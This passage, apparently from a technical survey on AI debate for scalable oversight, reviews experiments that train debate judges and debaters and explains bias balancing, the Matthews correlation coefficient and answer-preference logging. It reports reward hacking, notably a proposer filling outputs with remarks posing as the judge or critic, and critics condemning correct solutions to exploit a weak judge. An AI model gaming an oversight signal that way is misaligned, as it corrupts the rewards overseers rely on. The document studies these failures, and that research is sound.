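To remove this incentive, the experimenter asks the blind judge every training question in both orders and sorts the questions by whether the judge answered correctly. In the second set, the judge gets 64 questions right and 16 wrong. The experimenter can count each of those 16 four times in training, or train on all 16 plus a random 16 of the 64. Either way, the judge's favourite answer is correct half the time, and the leaning falls to zero, as it did with the first set.

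Discarding questions wastes data, but repeating a few questions makes it easier for the judge to memorise their answers. Using new debates for the repeated questions only partly helps, because the correct answers stay the same.

A set of questions can also be balanced overall only because two of the judge's preferences cancel out. Suppose the judge likes familiar phrases, which are right 80% of the time, and cautious answers, which are right 20% of the time. Training would keep the first preference and reverse the second. The experimenter should therefore balance the questions within each subject and within each kind of answer that the judge is known to favour.

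However, balancing would lower the judge's accuracy on new questions like those in the second set from 80% to 75%. That may be worthwhile if the judge will later rule on subjects where nobody knows how reliable its prior answers are. To check, the experimenter can keep whole subjects out of training, then compare the judge's accuracy on questions from those subjects that the original blind judge got right with its accuracy on those the blind judge got wrong.

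### Anthropic's 2023 experiment

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an experiment in which Ansh Radhakrishnan trained a judge on debates. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Radhakrishnan reduced each question's four options to two and used 1,586 questions for training and 500 for validation. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge could not.

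Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed because the models did not engage with their opponents, so each debater gave only an opening statement, without seeing the other's. Software checked the debaters' quotations against the passage, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, and the judge's prompt included an instruction to trust only verified quotations.

One debater model argued both sides, and its reward was the judge's log-odds for the answer it was defending. At first it also received a score from a preference model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer, but this proved unnecessary. The judge was trained on a random share of the questions, using supervised learning on the correct answers. A blind judge was trained on the same questions and answers without seeing the arguments.

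| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge's lead over the blind judge grew from 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. Each figure for the judge is an average over debaters from different stages of training, so the rise is unlikely to be due to stronger debaters.

The judge had not learned to spot correct answers from their wording, because the blind judge could have used the same clues and its score stayed flat. This control does not test whether the judge learned about the stories from the arguments in the training debates. Several QuALITY questions can share a story, and the validation questions were chosen at random, so some quotations in the training debates may have been relevant to them.

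The control also doesn't show whether the judge's leaning weakened, since a judge that learned to give verified quotations more weight would improve even if its leaning stayed the same. The percentages do give a minimum for how often the arguments corrected the judge. After training, the blind judge was wrong on about 165 of the 500 questions, and the judge that read the arguments was right on about 54 more questions than the blind judge. The arguments must therefore have corrected at least 54 of those 165 errors, or 33%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 18% before training. The true rates could be higher, and they may not have risen, because the judge may instead have learned to abandon fewer right answers.

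Judge accuracy depended heavily on whether the two debaters were equally strong, though less so for the trained judge. It did not clearly rise when both debaters improved. All the validation questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the experiment does not show how accurate the trained judge would be on another subject.

### Judges that can read everything the debaters can

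In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024) repeated the comparison without a hidden text. They used MMLU-Pro questions on subjects such as maths, chemistry, law and history, and paired the correct answer with the most plausible wrong one. They trained each judge on 500 debates and its blind counterpart on the same questions, then tested both on 1,000 new questions, with each debate in both orders.

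| Judge | Blind | Debaters are the judge's own model | Debaters are GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 82.9% (not significant) | same as previous column |

An untrained GPT-3.5 judge did no better than the trained blind judge with any of the debaters. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped the judge use GPT-4o's arguments, although it still gained little from GPT-3.5's.

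Training the judge on a mixture of debaters, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, gave no benefit. The researchers presume that the judge learned to ignore the debates. This would follow from the update rule if the weaker debaters' arguments provided little evidence about which answer was correct. Training would then reduce the weight the judge gives to all arguments, and the judge would keep its prior answer.

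### A judge trained before its debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, before training any debaters. They needed reliable probabilities to use as rewards, and the original model was overconfident. It also agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants defended the correct answer only half the time. Such faults matter in training because a few wrong verdicts can cause large errors in what a model learns, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*.

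The training data were 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier studies. The judge model learned to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence, and about 10% of the human verdicts were wrong. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate and better calibrated, meaning its probabilities came closer to how often it was right.

A judge trained on human verdicts can also learn human preferences. If people tend to choose "exploratory research" when they are unsure, training rewards the judge for doing the same, and balancing the questions by their correct answers would not fully remove that reward. The risk was probably small here because the human judges had little reason to prefer a particular answer about an unfamiliar story.

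Arnesen and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B to debate. It first imitated transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then improved through self-play. Each debate had two turns, and in each turn one debater wrote two versions of its speech, which gave the judge four possible debates to score. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer across the debates that included that speech.

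The researchers used a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the better of two responses. The usual method records only which response is better. Theirs also used the size of the difference, with a target probability of

P = σ(γ(C₀ − C₁))

for preferring the first speech. C₀ and C₁ are the scores of the two speeches, σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and γ was 7 for debate. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of about 80%. Both speeches defend the same answer, so most of the judge's leaning cancels in the comparison. Two rounds of training each added 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions.

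The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% after imitation to 67% at the end of training. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), even though the judge's weights stayed fixed and the debaters never saw the correct answers. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar gain.

The researchers tested 433 questions and excluded those that shared a story with the training transcripts. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy. In single consultancy, the judge reads one side. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sides together, but neither consultant has seen the other's argument. The last two columns divide the questions by whether the debater model, after imitation training, chose to defend the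 correct answer, which it did 66% of the time.

| Format | All questions | Debater model chose correctly | Debater model chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Ensembling reduces the effect of a judge's habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking, but not the effect of an answer preference. Let s be the extra log-odds the judge gives any speaker's answer. The judge gives answer A log-odds of s + b + w_A after hearing the consultant for A, and answer B log-odds of s − b + w_B after hearing the consultant for B. Subtracting the second from the first removes s and leaves 2b + w_A − w_B.

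Debate was only two points more accurate than double consultancy, and debates with a single turn did as well as those with two. Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore came from the judge reading both sides, and the rebuttals added little. Competition during training may still have improved the arguments. The final debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than debaters trained only by imitation, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more as training progressed. Debaters' win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge also had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the trained judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

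In debate, the judge was 17 points less accurate on questions where the debater model would have chosen the wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues treat these questions as harder, which could explain the gap. The debater may also have argued better for the answer it preferred, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from this comparison.

Fine-tuning changed how much the judge trusted consultants. The trained judge sided with the first Llama consultant only 36% of the time, possibly because its training transcripts came from people and GPT-4 Turbo, whose arguments were better or had a different style. The experiment does not measure whether fine-tuning reduced the judge's answer preferences.

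### Discussions with balanced stances

In *Stimulate the Critical Thinking of LLMs via Debiasing Discussion*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that take part in discussions rather than judge them. They argue that models give in to users partly because most training examples contain only one point of view. To supply more points of view, they generated more than 200,000 discussions in which copies of GPT-4 Turbo defended different answers to multiple-choice questions, criticised each other and agreed on a conclusion. The model that wrote the conclusion was told the correct answer.

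Four open models, each with about seven billion parameters, learned to imitate these discussions. A second training stage reinforced discussions that reached the correct answer and discouraged those that did not.

In the main test, a model answered a question and a simulated user then argued for a different answer. Xiao and colleagues measured bias with the correct agreement rate:

CAR = (agreement with users who are right) − (agreement with users who are wrong)

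Averaged over models and question sets, it rose from 0.087 to 0.672. Agreement with users who were right rose from 61% to 77%, and agreement with users who were wrong fell from 55% to 11%.

The user always disagreed with the model, so on a two-answer question the measure equals the share of wrong answers the model corrects minus the share of right answers it abandons. A model that always gives in and a model that never changes its answer both score zero. The measure shows whether the model changes its answer at the right times, but not which answers it prefers or why. The large fall in agreement with wrong users shows mainly that these models became less deferential, whereas the problem with a debate judge that has a firm answer preference is that it isn't deferential enough.

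Some of the improvement may also reflect knowledge, because the training discussions and the tests used the same four question collections. After training, Vicuna-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 56% to 73% even without discussion. Llama 3 provides better evidence of transfer because it was trained only on discussions of MMLU exam questions. Its accuracy after discussion rose by 6 to 9 points on the three other collections. Before this training, discussion had made it less accurate than a majority vote over its own answers, so the final gains over that vote were smaller, between 1 and 6 points.

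### New questions and stronger debaters

When a question has no answer key, experts can rate the arguments instead. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B on such ratings to judge critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. The judge gave each critique a digit from 0 to 9. The loss compared its probabilities for the ten digits with a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so it penalized near misses less than large ones.

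Before training, the judge gave very high ratings to 29% of the worst critiques written by models and 10% of the worst written by people. After training, it gave none of them very high ratings. The improvement persisted when the researchers had the critiques rewritten. This makes it less likely that the judge simply learned to distrust the style of models, which wrote most of the poor critiques in the data. On one test split, the error in ranking critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data and to 0.053 after twelve.

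Fine-tuned judges often do worse on questions they have not seen. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. On maths problems, 17 of 18 judges did worse on new questions than on new responses to questions from their training, by up to 10.2 percentage points. The new questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so a change of subject does not explain the gap. Memorisation could explain part of it, since a judge that has memorised the answer does not need to weigh the responses.

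Judges trained on responses from weaker models were also 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on responses from stronger ones. Retraining the judges on the stronger models' responses raised their accuracy on those responses by 0.3 to 7.6 points. These judges compared separate responses rather than debates, but a debate judge may also become less accurate as its debaters improve. In the 2023 experiment, Radhakrishnan kept updating the judge while the debaters trained, whereas the judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* stayed frozen.

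## Training the debaters against a fixed judge

A fixed judge's preferences don't change while the debaters train. If it prefers "exploratory research" in a blind test before training, it will show the same preference afterward. Training can therefore help only by changing the answers the debaters propose or the arguments the judge reads. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so their self-play training could change only the arguments. In 2026, two teams trained models in proposer-critic debate, where the proposer writes its own answer, which lets training change both the answers and the arguments.

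In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, as in the 2018 proposal, the developer keeps only the first answer after training, so the main measure of success is how often the proposer is right.

### Leaning toward a verdict or toward an answer

In both experiments, the judge reads one proposal and rules it correct or incorrect. A judge can lean toward one verdict regardless of the proposal. A lenient judge, for example, would accept both "exploratory research" and "restricted an existing market" too readily, whereas a judge with an answer preference accepts one of them more readily than the other.

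*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) measures verdict leaning as the judge's acceptance rate minus the rate at which people accept the same answers. When most example verdicts in the prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted 86.0% of answers to one set of questions about videos, 29.5 percentage points more than people did. Examples that were mostly rejections had no matching effect.

Which way a judge leans depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, found that model judges mostly lean toward accepting. One judge accepted 33.6% of wrong maths solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, but another accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

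The two leanings affect training differently. Suppose the judge's log-odds of accepting answer a are

L_a = v + b_a + w_a

where v is its verdict leaning, b_a its preference for that answer and w_a the net weight of the arguments. For two proposals on the same question, v is the same and cancels in the comparison. A strict judge and a lenient one therefore rank the proposals in the same order, although an extreme leaning makes their rewards nearly equal. The answer preference does not cancel, and can put the wrong answer first.

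Neither team measured answer preference. On maths problems, the judge might accept whole numbers more readily than fractions, and the published results would not separate the resulting errors from the others.

### A proposer and a critic on maths problems

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as the reward. The model being trained acted as both the proposer, who wrote a solution ending in a final answer, and the critic, who argued against it. In each role, it could first reason in text that the judge and the opponent did not see.

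The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker, frozen model. It judged eight times, independently, whether the final answer was correct, and the proposer's reward was the fraction of verdicts that accepted the answer. If six of the eight accepted it, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

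The researchers compared this with training against the same judge without a critic, and with training that used the true answers as the reward. In the two judged conditions, they used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, and true answers raised it by 4.7. Dividing the first gain by the second gives the share of the gap that debate closed:

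(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

This percentage is less certain than the order of the three results. It pools four debate runs and three runs without a critic, but relies on only one run that used true answers. The percentage would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

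The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or the critic, and the judge's own assessments were getting shorter and more superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer who doesn't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so this stability matters more in practice than the two-point difference at the peak.

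Debate needed more training to reach that point. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer.

In another test, a prompt told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. Training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic, so the reward can override an instructed preference for wrong answers. An instruction is probably easier to override than a mistaken belief, since the model could still solve many of the problems.

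In the other test, the judge compared two solutions and picked the one it considered better, so it could not lean toward accepting or rejecting both. The proposer still learned to exploit this judge faster than one that read a single solution, which means that a bias toward one verdict was not the only weakness. The researchers attribute the result to the judge preferring solutions for reasons other than correctness. These could include an answer preference as well as a preference for a style.

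### The Matthews correlation coefficient

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct proposals the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct proposals it rejects. TN is the number of wrong proposals it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong proposals it accepts. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when verdicts have no relation to correctness and −1 when every verdict is wrong.

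Suppose 70 of 100 proposals are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is right 81% of the time, with an MCC of 0.53. A judge that accepts all 100 has an MCC of 0 by convention, so MCC helps detect verdicts given regardless of correctness, as macro-F1 does in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, rewrite the formula as

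MCC = J · √[φ(1 − φ) / β(1 − β)]

φ is the share of proposals that are correct, β is the share the judge accepts, and J is the judge's acceptance rate for correct proposals minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The judge's verdict leaning is β − φ. In the example, J is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, φ is 70% and β is 75%, so the judge leans 5 percentage points toward accepting.

The MCC can change even if J does not. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, warns that the MCC depends on the share of cases that are correct, and in training that share is the proposer's accuracy. The judge in the example would have an MCC of 0.52 if 75% of proposals were correct and 0.42 if 90% were. But between 65% and 75%, its MCC would change by less than 0.02, so changes in accuracy within that range would explain little of the steady fall the researchers saw without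 a critic.

The formula has no term for answer preference, so the MCC would be the same whether the judge accepted those 12 wrong proposals because it favours their answers or because it made 12 unrelated mistakes.

### Word limits on the critic

The stable result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor longer text. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any that went over. Accuracy was similar across the caps, though critics became more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated the debate.

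A short critique may leave out the explanation that a weak judge needs. If the eighth step of a solution contains a subtle error, the critic may have room to name the step but not to show why it fails. The omission could do more harm when the judge has an answer preference, because a judge already inclined to accept an answer needs more evidence to reject it.

The wording of the critic's instructions mattered much less. One prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another instructed it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Trained critics behaved the same way under both, because training rewarded them only when the judge rejected the proposal. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also raised trivial objections.

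The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, using true answers and a fixed proposer, but the critic improved slowly. When they rewarded it for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do so well. The critic could therefore often classify an answer correctly without being able to convince the judge. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from, or that the judge may be too resistant to changing its first assessment. Such resistance would also make answer preferences harder to correct. The researchers did not investigate which explanation was right.

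Letting the proposer reply to the critique helped when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge's MCC then held up best when the proposer could reply, less well with a critique alone and worst with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the usual judge, preliminary tests showed no benefit from the reply.

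### Better proposals from worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on harder questions from MATH, an older collection of competition problems. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the weak judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The critic spoke once in the shorter format, while the longer one also let the proposer reply and the critic speak again.

The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, its final accuracy under both debate formats was between the results of training on the proposer's case alone and training on true answers. But in the longer format, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. Critics had learned to condemn solutions forcefully whether or not they contained an error. Carro and colleagues interpret the results as showing both a gain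 in accuracy and judge hacking.

The proposer can improve under such a judge because training compares its attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct proposals and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts 40% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones. If half the proposals are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5%. A correct proposal still receives a higher average reward than a wrong one, but the difference shrinks from 0.50 to 0.35, so the proposer continues to learn more slowly.

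The difference in reward is again J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that if a judge's errors depend only on whether a proposal is correct, accuracy rises during training when J is positive, stays the same when it is zero and falls when it is negative. They confirmed this by adding random errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model that was learning to write Python programs.

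Errors that depend on something else in the proposal are more dangerous, because the proposer can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. An answer preference is an error of this kind. If the judge in the supersonic example accepts "exploratory research" 60% of the time after the debate and the restricted market 40% of the time, J is −0.20 on that question. Training then reinforces the wrong answer to that question, even if J is positive on average across all questions.

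Some evidence suggests that a proposer can easily learn to exploit the judge's errors. The Google DeepMind researchers found that gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems more fully than gains from training on true answers. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### Why the two experiments differ

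Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a proposal, was not rewarded for honesty, and spoke last. The main Google DeepMind format had the same three rules, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points instead to the models and problems. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise correct solutions before training, which left it little to learn as either proposer or critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and Janzer's team used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of the models' weights.

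The word limits may matter as much. The Google DeepMind critics also exploited the judge when they had no limit, and 768 tokens is enough for several times as many words as the strictest caps allowed. No experiment has varied the limit while keeping the models and problems the same.

The results also differ in strength. Wells and colleagues report one random seed per condition and spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the one-sided baseline. Their runs lasted about 100 steps, so they could have missed a later fall in accuracy. When they used Qwen itself as the judge, it classified proposals almost perfectly at the start, and accuracy was similar across the formats. It still came to reject more correct proposals, but more gradually.

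### Selecting arguments instead of training

Best-of-N selection can preview the effects of training with less compute than a full training run. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a model write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge scored each solution-critique pair using the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its verdict. Choosing the solutions that score best after critique imitates a trained proposer, and choosing the critiques that lower the score most imitates a trained critic.

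Nobody has to draw new samples to vary the pressure. If a solution has rank r among N, where the best has rank N, the probability of choosing it as the best of n random draws is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being chosen. A larger n concentrates the choice on the solutions the judge rates highest, much as further training would.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as debater on 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programs and proofs but raised it by 20 points on puzzles. Adding an ordinary critic countered the losses. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made almost no further difference on average, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest gain. Stronger selection helped on five of ten programming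 questions because the critiques it selected included a working counterexample.

A follow-up comment on the post suggests averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques instead of picking the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programs with a rebuttal.

This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind team's preliminary runs, in which using a critic that was not being trained worked no better than using none. Best-of-N selection works on one question at a time, so it cannot reproduce a proposer that learns, over thousands of questions, how to get past a critic that never changes. It also chooses only among outputs the original model might write. Gould and colleagues consider success under selection necessary but not sufficient for a format to work in training.

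### A log for one question

To find out whether answer preference falls, the experimenter has to record which answer each proposal gives as well as whether that answer is correct. For the supersonic question, the experimenter saves two proposals before training, one for each answer. At each checkpoint, the current critic attacks both, and the judge rules on each many times. Without this step, there would be no new verdicts on "exploratory research" once the proposer stopped suggesting it.

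The experimenter also shows the judge each answer without any arguments and asks the debater the question directly in a prompt that doesn't mention a judge. The figures below are invented.

| Record | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Debater answers "exploratory research" when asked directly | 80% | 50% |
| Blind judge accepts research | 80% | 80% |
| Blind judge accepts the restricted market | 50% | 50% |
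| Judge accepts research after the critique | 40% | 10% |
| Judge accepts the restricted market after the critique | 50% | 20% |

The blind judge's log-odds are 1.39 for research and 0 for the restricted market. The difference, 1.39, is its preference for research, and the average, 0.69, is its leaning toward accepting. Neither can change while the judge is frozen. If these rows change by more than sampling error, the experimenter has probably altered the prompt or a setting.

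After the critique, the correct answer, the restricted market, leads by 0.41 in log-odds at the start and 0.81 at the end. The average log-odds of the two answers fall from −0.20 to −1.79, so the judge has become much stricter. The correct answer earns 10 percentage points more than the wrong one at both checkpoints, so the proposer still has a reason to choose it. Recording only the judge's acceptance of the correct answer, which drops from 50% to 20%, would make this result look like a failure. The judge's preference has not weakened, but the debate outweighs it.

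The first row shows that the debater now chooses research less often. It may have learned about supersonic airliners, or its preference for the phrase may have weakened. A partner question can help distinguish these explanations. For example, it could offer the same two answers for nuclear fusion, where research is correct. The debater's preference for research is the average of its log-odds for that answer on the two questions, and its ability to tell the questions apart is half the difference between those log-odds.

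| | Chooses research, supersonic | Chooses research, fusion | Preference for research | Ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 90% | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| End, if it learned | 50% | 97% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| End, if the preference fell | 50% | 69% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Accuracy on the supersonic question improves equally in both cases. Average accuracy over the two questions rises from 55% to about 74% if the debater learned, but only to about 60% if its preference fell, because the debater then also gives fewer correct answers about fusion.

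The experimenter needs many pairs of questions, because a debater that learned a single fact about aviation would change its answer to only one question in a pair, which would also lower the average. Over many pairs on subjects outside the training data, such gains in knowledge should affect both kinds of question about equally. The experimenter should also keep the same log for a run without a critic. If the debater's preference falls as far in that run, the critic did not cause the drop.
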